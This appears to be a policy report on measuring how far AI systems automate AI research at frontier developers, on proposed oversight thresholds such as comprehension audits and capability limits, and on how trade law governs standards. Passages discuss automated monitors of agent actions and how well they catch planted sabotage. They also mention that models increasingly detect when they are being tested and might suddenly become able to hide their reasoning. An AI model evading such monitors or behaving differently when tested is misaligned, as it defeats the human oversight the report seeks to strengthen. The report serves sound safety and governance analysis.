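In September 2026 Anthropic applied Epoch's scale to its own work and called the result the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* described it as a prototype built from the company's internal work records, including Slack messages. The index showed that Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and that no measured area had reached level 5.

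"Leads" means level 4, so a person still supervises the work and approves the result. News reports sometimes described this more loosely. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* also reports that Claude "collaborates" with staff on about 90% of their work, a figure that includes the 26% that Claude leads.

Bodkin and colleagues point out that people can approve work without understanding it. A researcher could ask Claude to speed up a training program, see that the new version passes its tests, and approve 2,000 lines of code without reading them. The task could still count as level 4. Neither the index nor OpenAI's figures measure whether staff understand what they approve.

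Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way to inform the public, but Anthropic supplied the work being rated, the records of that work and the models that rated it. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of standard methods, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The records could also leave out decisions that people made in conversation.

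The headline figure also exaggerates how suddenly things changed, because it counts only work that has passed a cut-off. Suppose all of Anthropic's research had been at level 3 in February and 26% of it had moved to level 4 by August. The share at level 4 would have risen from zero to 26%, but the average level would have risen only from 3.00 to 3.26. Both figures describe the same change, so a standard should probably require companies to report the share of research at each level.

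A standard would also need to specify how to weight the tasks. If AI leads three of ten tasks, its share is 30% by number of tasks, but only 10% by time if those three take up 10% of researchers' working hours. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic believes any frontier developer could reproduce the index with its own data and outside validation. That seems right for the procedure, but the results would be comparable only if every developer used the same tasks, weights and rating rules.

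#### Oversight and computing power

Anthropic published figures on oversight and computing power at the same time. About 30,000 agents were working at any moment on its most-used internal platform, and an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. In August the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions. A second system examined work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which around 50 reached a person.

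A low blocking rate could mean that agents rarely do anything wrong or that the monitor rarely catches it. One in 47,000 is about 21,000 blocked decisions per billion. Assuming every block was justified, each billion decisions included about 24,000 harmful ones if the monitor caught 90% of them, or more than 200,000 if it caught 10%. Red-teaming could help distinguish these cases by measuring how much planted sabotage the monitor catches.

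During one week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. The share was about 12% for AI-driven research alone. The company cautions that safety research can take a lot of human time without needing much computing power.

### OpenAI's measures

Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had published *Research acceleration* (2026), which mostly counted what agents and researchers do, whereas Anthropic rated how much of the work AI leads. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than total human working time.

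An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. A researcher who keeps three agents running for eight hours uses three agent-workdays, however much work the agents complete. The ratio doesn't measure output, and it could fall if agents became faster at the same work. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Its data covers most but not all agent use.

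The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices the company charges outside customers, while the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth. Researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

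The company then sorted its agents' output tokens into Epoch's six categories. Every category had grown since January. Writing code for research and infrastructure was the largest category at the start of the year, and technical help and monitoring runs grew notably. High-level planning remained a very small share. Token counts are a poor measure of planning, though, because an agent might write 50,000 tokens of code and then recommend in one sentence that the team abandon the project.

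#### Success and intervention

OpenAI also examined whether agents succeeded at the work researchers gave them. An AI classifier judged the outcome of each task and grouped tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them. Between January and July, success rates generally rose across several of these groups. However, over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

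These figures are a closer measure of research output than running time is, but they leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier considered uncertain. Suppose it judged 40 tasks successful, 10 failed and 50 uncertain. The reported success rate would be 80%, although the true rate could be from 40% to 90%. It also matters whether agents needed help to succeed. If they succeed at 70% of tasks and half of those successes involve an intervention, they succeed unaided at 35% of tasks.

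Interventions also differ in meaning, since a researcher may be correcting a serious mistake or only adding a request. Bodkin and colleagues consider the intervention rate the closest available proxy for human understanding, but note that people can intervene because they dislike a result without understanding the code that produced it.

Based on its measurements, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company says people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Outsiders can't test whether OpenAI has reached its goal from the published percentages, because these don't show which tasks researchers chose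 to delegate.

#### What happened when OpenAI restricted a model

One set of OpenAI's figures shows how useful records of computing power can be. On 7 August the company placed extra security restrictions on its newest model, Astra, because of evidence about its skill at cyberattacks. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

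The total therefore barely changed despite the steep fall in activity on the restricted model, and researchers had apparently switched much of their work to other models. This switch is visible only when the two figures are compared, so a standard for reporting computing power would need both.

### The acceleration factor

None of these measures shows the acceleration factor, which is how many times faster AI progress is with AI's help than it would be without it. At a factor of two, a company makes in one year the progress that would otherwise take it two. Nobody can observe the slower rate, because there is no second copy of the company working without AI.

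One way to estimate the factor is to add up the time saved on each kind of work. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

acceleration = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Amdahl's law gives the speedup of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. Suppose AI writes 95% of a company's code and makes coding, which took 40% of research time, ten times faster. Research as a whole then runs 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/10) = 1.56 times faster. The company could truthfully report any of these three figures.

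If AI also produced so much code that people needed longer to review it, part of the gain would disappear. In the last row of this table, review originally takes 10% of research time and then doubles.

| What changes | Acceleration of the whole process |
|---|---|
| Coding becomes ten times faster | 1.56 |
| Coding takes no time at all | 1.67 |
| Coding becomes ten times faster, but review takes twice as long | 1.35 |

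According to The Next Web, Anthropic found that human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code, and called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

Automating an additional share of the work also produces a larger speedup as automation advances. Under the same formula, making the first 10% of the work ten times faster speeds up the whole by about 10%. When 90% of the work is ten times faster, the whole is 5.3 times faster, and automating the last 10% to the same degree makes it ten times faster. An index of the share automated would rise by ten points for either the first or the last 10%. Chan and colleagues warn that removing the final bottleneck could greatly accelerate progress while hardly changing the metrics.

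The calculation assumes that researchers do the same work in the same proportions as before. But faster coding may lead them to try more ideas, some of which will wait for computing power instead of for programmers. Saving research time also doesn't guarantee progress, since a team can finish more experiments and learn little from them.

The alternative is to look for acceleration in the results, such as a sustained rise in compute efficiency. This requires a record of progress from before AI helped much, and a way to separate AI's contribution from those of extra staff, extra computing power and luck. In its May review, METR also criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking that AI might substantially accelerate research well before automating all of it.

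The most detailed outside attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR extensive access to non-public data. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

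This uncertainty affected a companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Access to a company's records is therefore not enough by itself to determine how much AI is accelerating its research.

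### Which measures are ready for a standard

Tests of AI research skills are the easiest to standardise now, because outsiders can run them and the government institutes have already written guidance on how. That guidance still has limits, especially for agents. The tests would give some early warning of automation but would not measure it.

Capital share, computing use and permission lists are also close to ready, although they need company records. For capital share, tax law already defines research spending, and accountants already separate computing costs from wages. A standard would have to define the categories of computing use, such as training, experiments and internal agents. It would also have to name the actions that permission lists must cover, such as starting a training run or changing the code of a live product. An auditor could compare each list with the logs to check whether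 people grant the approvals it requires.

Agent-workdays, the share of code written by AI, and success and intervention rates need more precise definitions. A committee could settle most of these fairly quickly. It could decide whether an agent waiting for a result counts as working, whether answering an agent's question is an intervention, and how to report uncertain outcomes. The resulting numbers would be comparable, but they would still measure activity or task performance rather than progress.

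Rating automation levels and AI's role in high-stakes decisions requires judgement, even with precise definitions. A second rater who disagreed with Anthropic's ratings for a tenth of the work could put the share at level 4 anywhere from 16% to 36%. A standard could require at least two independent raters, with people rating a sample of the tasks, and require companies to publish how often the raters agreed. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor such measures, so it could try this before any committee writes the standard.

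The acceleration factor is the measure least ready to be standardized, though it is probably the one governments most want. A standard could specify the baseline period, the measure of progress and the assumptions that a company must disclose, but it couldn't yet prescribe a calculation that would give two competent teams the same answer. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep the best evidence secret.

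## Thresholds for human oversight of automated research

A company could measure the automation of its research perfectly and still not know when to slow down. Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics but did not say what values would be dangerous. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said how high its published automation figures would have to be for it to limit its work.

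A threshold has four parts: a measure, a value, someone who decides when a company has reached that value, and a consequence. The EU's emissions rule for cars has all four, with the European Commission deciding who has exceeded the target. Most thresholds for automated research leave at least one part unspecified. They differ mainly in what they measure, which may be the speed of research, the general capability of models, what researchers understand, or how a company has designed its oversight.

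### Research speed and model ability

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a threshold for automated research in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out what a developer will do as its models become more dangerous.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for automated AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research, shown by either an early or a late sign. The early sign is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The late sign is a generational improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

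At the High level, OpenAI must meet a set security standard. At the Critical level, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this could let OpenAI resume development once it has specified those measures, even if it hasn't yet put them in place, although the framework elsewhere requires safeguards during the development of any Critical model.

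Anthropic's threshold is only about the speed of AI progress. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the April 2026 wording, which has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, compared with what it would expect without significant help from AI. Second, it must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling.

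In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain. A company could therefore double its researchers' productivity without coming near the threshold.

In practice, these thresholds have so far led to written arguments. Anthropic discusses automated research in its risk reports. METR reviewed one of these reports and thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

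Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework sets a threshold for a model that has helped accelerate AI development, with "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google assigns such a model the third of its security levels, but does not define how much acceleration is substantial.

Security controls of this kind are mainly meant to stop outsiders from stealing a model or tampering with it. They don't require anyone to look more closely at what the model does in research. Of the consequences that OpenAI and Google have attached to these thresholds, only the halt at OpenAI's Critical level would change the research itself.

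Some developers use test scores instead. Magic, a smaller company, sets numerical thresholds on capability benchmarks for automated AI research, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Outsiders can check a score much more easily than a claim of "substantial" acceleration, but the threshold stops being useful once models saturate the benchmark.

#### Who decides

Each company decides for itself. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

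The standard of proof also affects when a threshold takes effect. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities for cyberattacks in a new model. A developer that acts when it can't rule out a capability will act earlier than one that waits for proof. The wording of the self-improvement threshold doesn't settle which rule applies.

A forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argued that independent bodies should decide instead. It noted that outside evaluators had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. METR has narrowed this gap by publishing a judgement on automated research for the later GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI still makes the decision.

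Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended vague commitments as early versions that companies should release, test and improve. He contrasted them with nuclear safety, where regulators can put numbers on a limited set of ways to damage a reactor core. He suggested that critics pay less attention to missing rigour and more to how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions, such as the unwritten Critical standard.

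#### A common value for research speed

Anterola and colleagues looked for a value that all three companies had implicitly accepted. They found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds imply the same amount of extra progress if OpenAI's "several months" means three. A year at double speed brings 24 months of progress in 12, and three months at five times normal speed bring 15 months of progress in three, so both put the company a year ahead of the trend.

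They chose the five-times version as a minimum that every company should be able to accept, because it takes more advanced AI to trigger it. A company crosses the threshold if

(C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁) ≥ 5 · r₀, with t₂ − t₁ of at least three months,

where *C₁* and *C₂* are the scores of an older and a newer model from that company on the Epoch Capabilities Index, *t₁* and *t₂* are their release dates, and *r₀* is the company's rate of progress in a fixed past period.

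The past period has to stay fixed. If the rate of progress doubled every year, a comparison with the previous year would always give a factor of two and never reach five. A comparison with the first year would reach eight after three years.

The worked example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The baseline, taken from two older Claude models, was 16.4 points a year. Progress was 2.7 times as fast as the baseline, and Mythos did not cross the threshold.

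That rate is still above the doubling in Anthropic's policy, but this doesn't show that Anthropic had reached its threshold, because more computing power might explain part of the gain. The estimate is also rough, because it relies on scores read from Anthropic's system card and a baseline drawn between two models. The rate is clearly below the common threshold, but it is uncertain whether it meets the one in Anthropic's policy.

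The calculation also detects acceleration late. Mythos's score reflects the work of people and earlier models, so any acceleration that Mythos brings will show only in its successors' scores. A company could also lower its apparent rate by delaying a release, so Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model became available inside the company.

### A first limit on general capability

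A limit on general capability could take effect earlier, because a developer can track a base model's log-perplexity during training. Pachocki proposed such a limit in his OpenAI essay of 22 November. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to pass it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. They would then agree on the next limit.

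His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects today's methods for auditing models to become less effective as models improve, partly because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

OpenAI adopted the idea as company policy eight days later, in a statement of 30 November that chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman co-wrote, according to A News. The statement called for "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and for requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people or other systems can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions. It argued that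 shared standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind, and cited its own pause in September as an example of how caution can put a developer at a disadvantage.

The proposal specifies what to measure and what would follow from reaching the limit, but it does not set a value for the limit. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, but he did not name that range as the limit. OpenAI also does not say who would decide that a developer had reached the limit or the milestone, and it concedes that interpreting the standards will take some judgement.

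Monitorability would need its own measure and threshold. One option is to plant sabotage in an agent's work and require the monitor to catch, say, 95% of it. But the developer has to show that it can monitor models beyond the limit, and it can't test a monitor on a model it has promised not to build. The proposals don't resolve this problem. The developer could test the monitor on models just below the limit and extrapolate, although a new ability to hide reasoning might appear suddenly. Or it could train the more capable model and keep it out of use during the tests, but then the limit would apply to using models, not building them.

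The measure also fits the first principle badly, because OpenAI wants to limit AI's intelligence relative to people, and log-perplexity on a company's code compares models only with one another. The limit wouldn't restrict automation directly, either. A laboratory could hand all its research to models below the limit without breaking the rule, even though Pachocki thinks developers should obviously avoid fully automated research without human oversight.

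### What researchers understand

Bodkin and colleagues would base the threshold on testing researchers instead of models. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors would question the researchers responsible for a piece of work, and the work would stop if the researchers couldn't explain it.

#### Choosing the work

Auditors examine a "contribution", a meaningful unit of research for which someone is accountable, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained. A contribution might include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, however much AI did.

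The auditors would work inside the company for months and could do a limited number of audits in each period. They would choose some contributions that are important or that seem, from the records, to have received little human attention. They would choose others at random to reveal trends.

If a share *f* of all contributions would fail an audit, the probability that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A 99% chance of finding one requires 17 audits if the failure rate is 25%, and 90 if it is 5%. Even if all 17 audits end in a pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence.

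#### The meeting and the grade

The auditors prepare without telling the team and then give short notice, so that nobody has time to cram. The meeting resembles an oral examination and might last up to 90 minutes. Researchers can use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. No individual has to know everything, as long as someone on the team can answer questions about each important aspect of the work.

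| Depth | What it applies to | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, and the process the team followed | Thorough answers |
| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results | Good familiarity and proper care |
| Limited | The inside of the model and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field as a whole knows |

Bodkin and colleagues set a "limited" depth of understanding to address the objection that nobody fully understands a deep learning model. Nuclear operators already have to pass examinations, but the principles behind a reactor, unlike those behind a deep learning model, are well understood. The test therefore covers whether researchers understand what they built and did, not why the resulting model behaves as it does.

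The grades are pass, conditional pass and failure. In one fictional example, a program tests many versions of a model and automatically sends the best one to other teams. The team leader explains the design well and says that the program leaves unfinished runs out of the ranking. In fact, it gives them the median score of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether that has happened, and the team fails.

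In another example, an engineer repeats a test after a strange result and reports only the second run. She can explain what she did and which causes she considered, but she can't justify leaving out the first run. Her team passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because the audit tests understanding, not scientific judgement. This keeps the grade clear, but it also lets a team pass with a wrong result.

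#### Stopping and escalating

After a failure, the team must pause work on the contribution, and the company must pause the release of any system that depends on it, including for internal use. Both pauses last until auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the same restrictions apply until it does. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

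After repeated failures, or failures in critical systems, the unit responsible would lose its authority to release anything. It would also have to withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. If failures were widespread, the company would have to revise its safety framework. Individuals would face no punishment, because people who fear for their jobs have a reason to hide what they don't know.

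This is the most complete of the proposed thresholds. It has a measure, a failing grade, named decision-makers and a graduated response. Its main omission is the number of failures that count as a pattern. Bodkin and colleagues leave that number to each company's safety framework, and a company under competitive pressure could set it leniently.

Nobody has yet tried the audits at a frontier developer. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. Each contribution would take about 45 auditor hours, and the auditors would be as skilled as the researchers they question. Two auditors would grade each topic separately, with a target of at least 90% agreement. If they agreed much less often, the grade would be too unreliable to justify stopping anyone's work.

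#### Related proposals

The audits build on the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, which Lin and colleagues proposed earlier in 2026. Bodkin and colleagues describe it as the level of human understanding below which oversight is no longer meaningful. To find this level, Lin and colleagues propose regularly testing people without AI help, with institutions taking corrective action when understanding falls too low. They don't specify how a frontier developer should run the tests or which work should stop, and the audits are meant to supply those details.

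Executives who approve a model may understand even less of the detail than the engineers do. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a register in which decision-makers record how well they understand each part of a safety argument and whether their decision depends on that part. In one sample entry, someone knows what the oversight controls are for but not how well they work, which the decision depends on. That person then has to resolve the gap, justify deferring to someone else, or not decide. Unlike the audits, these entries rely on people being honest about what they don't understand, and one sample comment is a warning that people can feel they understand a well-built argument before they do.

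### Evidence from open-source projects

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of falling attention in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations involved in AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. Their unit of analysis was the merged pull request, a proposed change that a project has accepted. They counted reviews and comments only if a person other than the author made them within eight weeks.

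By the last quarter, about 17% of proposed changes carried traces of AI use. Many tools leave no trace, so this is a minimum for the share of changes made with AI. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted rose by 183%. The table shows separately the 42 accounts that merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review rate, no traces of AI | 78% | 79% |
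| Human review rate, traces of AI | none found | 71% |
| Human review rate, high-volume accounts | 49% | 20% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, no traces of AI | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, traces of AI | none found | 1.44 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, high-volume accounts | 1.8 | 0.80 |

The gap in review rates is weaker evidence than the fall in comments. The difference between changes with and without traces of AI disappears when the projects are weighted by their number of contributors, so a few busy projects may explain it. The high-volume accounts were identified only by how much they submitted, so they may not be using AI. In a fixed set of 332 active repositories, the typical review rate for these accounts was about 40%, which suggests much of the decline came from projects that were new or had become more active.

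The fall in comments partly reflects larger changes. For changes without traces of AI, the study's figures imply that the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments per change fell from about 1.45 to 1.10. Reviewers therefore wrote about a quarter fewer comments on each change, a smaller drop than the headline figure of about half suggests. The trend is still worrying, because longer changes need more attention.

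A randomised experiment that Bodkin and colleagues cite provides more direct evidence about understanding. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and became worse at reading and debugging code. But they were learners on a short task, so experienced researchers might be less affected.

### Requirements on the design of oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, notice when something goes wrong, interpret the output correctly, disregard the output, and stop the system. They should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much.

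These duties depend on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Bodkin and colleagues note that the article doesn't make clear how much the overseers have to understand. The article also requires a design that makes understanding possible, whereas a comprehension audit would test whether the overseers had understood.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers systems as different as software for sorting job applications and medical devices, so a single numerical threshold for human oversight would be hard to choose. For remote biometric identification, however, the article generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers could be exact there because each match is a separate decision with a clear answer. Starting a large training run is also a separate decision, so a standard could require two people to explain the plan independently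 before it begins. Such a rule would be much harder to write for the thousands of small choices that agents make during an experiment.

ISO/IEC's documents are similarly general. ISO/IEC TS 8200, on controllability, covers how to observe an AI system's state and transfer control of the system. SC 42 has also worked on guidance for human oversight (ISO/IEC 42105). Such guidance has to suit both chatbots and driverless trains, so it describes what to consider and leaves the threshold values to the organisation.

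Auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, check whether the right processes exist but don't test what staff understand. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold accredited certificates that cover model development. Yet OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A company can have a sound oversight process even if the people involved no longer follow the work.

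The standard could still support stricter rules. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that a company could add comprehension audits to its own controls under ISO/IEC 42001. The existing clauses on correcting failures and on management review would then cover what happens after an audit.

### Does a concrete line drift from the risk?

Many researchers doubt that any exact threshold would work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from frontier developers, universities and other organisations, held in August and September 2025. They were split over red lines, limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments.

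One forecasting researcher argued that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or worried that a line set too early could block useful work and one set too late would be useless.

The interviews can't show how common these views are, because only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and ten of those came through the interviewers' contacts and recommendations. The remark about concrete lines is one person's argument and should be judged on its merits.

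An earlier version of the threshold in Anthropic's policy, quoted by Chan and colleagues, was compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This gave a fixed period for comparison, but a company could have crossed the threshold just by buying more computing power. The later wording excludes this case by comparing progress with what would have happened without AI's help. It measures the risk more directly but is harder to apply, because nobody can observe what would have happened without that help.

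But vague thresholds can drift too. Google could read "substantially accelerating" as one and a half times the old rate or as five times, and it would have a commercial reason to prefer the higher figure as its models improved. A concrete threshold is harder to reinterpret, and everyone can at least see the gap between what it measures and the risk. A former researcher at a frontier developer made a similar point when he called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

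How closely a measure must track risk depends on what happens when a threshold is crossed. If crossing it only triggers an outside review, a false alarm wastes a few weeks of work, so a crude measure will do. If crossing it stops a training run that costs billions of dollars, the measure has to track the risk much more closely, or developers will abandon the rule after the first false alarm. A sensible standard would therefore use numerical thresholds to trigger reviews and leave the decision to stop a training run to people who can examine the evidence.

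Almost all participants favoured transparency, and some preferred it to red lines. One wanted mandatory reporting and monitoring so that people could make informed decisions as the technology developed. With reporting, nobody has to choose a threshold value too early, but somebody still has to decide when the reported results are bad enough to act on.

### One laboratory, several answers

A single hypothetical case best shows how these thresholds differ. At one laboratory, agents write nearly all the code and run most experiments. Its latest model gained 16 points on a capability index in four months, a gain that used to take a year. Its base model has a log-perplexity of 0.74, and the next is on course for 0.69. Developers have agreed not to go below a first limit of 0.70 unless their monitors catch 90% of planted sabotage, and this laboratory's monitor catches 70%.

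Auditors have examined 22 contributions and failed three, including the program that decides which experiments get computing power. Every agent has a trained supervisor and a stop button, and all approvals are on record.

| Threshold | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Five times the past rate for three months | Not reached, at three times | None |
| Anthropic's doubling | Possibly reached, if AI caused much of the gain | A dispute over the cause |
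| OpenAI's High level | Probably reached | Stronger security |
| Google's "substantial" acceleration | Depends on the reading | Perhaps stronger security |
| First limit on log-perplexity | Not reached yet, but the next model would pass it | Better monitoring before the next model |
| Comprehension audits | Three failures | Work on three contributions stops |
| Design rules like those in Article 14 | Met | None |

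The audits have the largest immediate effect. A failed audit also blocks internal use, so the laboratory would have to stop using the program that allocates computing power, and most of its experiments might stop too. The limit on log-perplexity wouldn't affect current research but would delay the next model.

Other changes at the laboratory would show up in different measures. If it bought ten times as much computing power and its researchers understood everything they built, it might cross the speed threshold while passing every audit. If it trained no new models but let its agents choose the experiments, its index score and log-perplexity would stay the same, and only the audits would be likely to detect the loss of human control.

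The laboratory could also choose which result to publish. It could truthfully announce that it was below both the common speed threshold and the agreed capability limit in the same month that its researchers failed to explain how their program allocated computing power. To prevent this, a standard would have to require companies to report all their results together, including failures.

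## How national regulators adopt international standards selectively

A law could stop a developer from publishing only its flattering results, but it would first need a method of measurement. Lawmakers often take such methods from international standards, usually through selective adoption, in which a country adopts some standards or clauses and changes or leaves out others.

National standards bodies use three labels, taken from an ISO and IEC guide, to describe how closely a national standard follows an international one. An "identical" standard repeats the international text with only editorial changes. A "modified" standard contains technical changes but identifies and explains them, while a "not equivalent" standard contains changes that it does not identify and explain. The labels do not indicate whether a standard is legally binding. A country can adopt a standard word for word without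 requiring anyone to follow it, and this is common with AI standards.

### The trade rule and its exceptions

Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to use relevant international standards, "or the relevant parts of them", as a basis for their technical regulations. This applies even to unfinished standards if their completion is imminent. Locks (2023), in slides on JTC 1's website, points to parallel duties for conformity assessment and for voluntary national standards.

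The treaty's wording lets governments be quite selective. A government may use only the relevant parts of a standard, and using a standard "as a basis" requires less than copying it. A government may also depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective. The treaty gives climate, geography and fundamental technological problems as examples, but allows other reasons. For conformity assessment, the listed reasons for departing from a standard include national security, which a government could plausibly cite if it wanted its own institute to test frontier models.

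A government that follows a standard gets some legal protection, because other countries must presume that its regulation doesn't create an unnecessary obstacle to trade unless they can show otherwise.

A dispute about tuna shows how broad the exception might be. The United States set conditions for labelling tuna "dolphin-safe", and Mexico argued that the United States should have based them on the standard of an international dolphin conservation agreement, the AIDCP. The panel that first heard the case found that Mexico hadn't shown this standard could achieve American objectives at the level of protection the United States had chosen. The WTO Appellate Body decided the point on other grounds and didn't rule on that finding. If later panels reason the same way, a country that wants closer oversight of automated research than an international standard provides could choose a higher level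 of protection, and a complaining country would have to prove that the standard could achieve that level.

Enforcement has also weakened. The WTO's Appellate Body stopped hearing new appeals in December 2019, so a country that loses a case can appeal and leave it unresolved. Most of the practical pressure now comes from the WTO committee where members notify one another of draft regulations and raise questions about those drafts. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) reports that AI rules have already come before that committee.

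### What counts as an international standard

The outcome of the tuna case depended on whether the AIDCP's document was an international standard. The Appellate Body held that an international standard must come from a body with recognised activities in standardisation, whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, without discrimination and at every stage of the work. The AIDCP did not meet this test because a new country needed an invitation, and the existing parties decided on invitations by consensus. The invitation would have been a formality only if every country interested in joining automatically received one.

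The rest of the test is more generous. The body needn't have standardisation as its main purpose, and a single standard can be enough. Evidence that it is "recognised" includes wide participation and adherence to six principles that WTO members agreed in 2000:

- transparency
- openness
- impartiality and consensus
- effectiveness and relevance
- coherence
- attention to the concerns of developing countries

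Recognition by the countries that wrote the standard may not be enough, because the duties apply to every WTO member. The judges did not decide whether the standard itself must be based on consensus.

Openness is a demanding condition. *Tuna* (2012), a comment on a trade-law blog, noted that the WTO itself would not meet it, because new members can join only if existing members agree.

Applied to the documents on AI measurement, the test would probably give these results.

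| Document | Would it qualify? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An International Standard from ISO/IEC | Yes | National bodies from every country can join |
| The Network's *Best Practice* | Probably not | It has ten members, and others would need an automatic right to join |
| NIST AI 800-2 | No | One country's agency wrote it |
| The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | No | It serves the law of one region |
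| A text agreed among frontier developers | No | Most countries' standards bodies would have no way in |

A regulator may still use a document that doesn't qualify, but the document gets no presumption in its favour, and other countries have no duty to use it. The Network could try to qualify by opening its membership, but it would risk losing the speed that comes from having ten members. Offering its text to SC 42 seems easier.

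### Is an AI model a product?

The trade agreement does not cover services, and an AI model that customers use over the internet could count as a product or a service. Da Fonseca Azevedo lists whether AI fits the agreement among the unresolved challenges, and *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO* argues that AI blurs the line between goods and services.

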